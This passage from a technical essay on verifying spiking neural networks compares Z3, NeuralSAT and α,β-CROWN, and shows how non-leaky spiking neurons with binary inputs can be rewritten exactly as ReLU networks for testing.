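The SMT approach itself is not the obstacle either. NeuralSAT uses the same overall framework as Z3 but replaces the general arithmetic part with one designed for neural networks. It settled 2,637 problems in the main track, although the judges counted another 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The spiking studies used Z3 unmodified, and they have no shared benchmark for comparing improvements. Tools for other questions about spiking networks are also at an early stage. *A Formal Tool for Verification of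 Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* notes that no earlier tool combined simulation and formal verification for such networks.

Building a specialised verifier may also take less work than it used to. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition with no incorrect answers, took two months' work with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. But its developers could use published methods for ReLUs and test it on years of public problems. Developers of a spiking verifier would have far fewer methods and problems to work with.

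On this evidence, immature tools explain most of the present gap, because Z3 already fails on very small spiking networks. The jumps are likely to matter more as the networks grow, as the missing proofs for binarised networks suggest.

A direct test is possible, because some spiking networks can be rewritten exactly as ReLU networks. Take neurons without a leak whose weights and thresholds are multiples of some unit, and let k be the number of units by which the potential exceeds the threshold. Since k is always a whole number, the spike is

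s = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(k + 1)).

This gives 1 when k is 0 or more and 0 when k is −1 or less. The neuron from the Z3 program has weights 0.6 and −0.5 and threshold 1, so its unit is 0.1. A potential of 1.2 gives k = 2 and a spike, while 0.7 gives k = −3 and no spike. Copying the network once per time step turns it into a deep but otherwise ordinary ReLU network.

The inputs must also stay binary. The competition's SAT ReLU problems enforce this by letting each input range from 0 to 1 and adding an output that is positive whenever any input is a fraction. One such output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. Requiring this output to be zero leaves only binary inputs. Another output can count the flips. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which have up to 100 binary inputs each.

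None of the spiking studies above tried this translation. It represents the jump as a very steep slope, so the bounds may still be loose. But if α,β-CROWN quickly settled the FashionMNIST checks that Z3 could not finish, the choice of tool would be the main reason for those failures. Testing all 3,920 flips for each image would show whether α,β-CROWN's answers were right.
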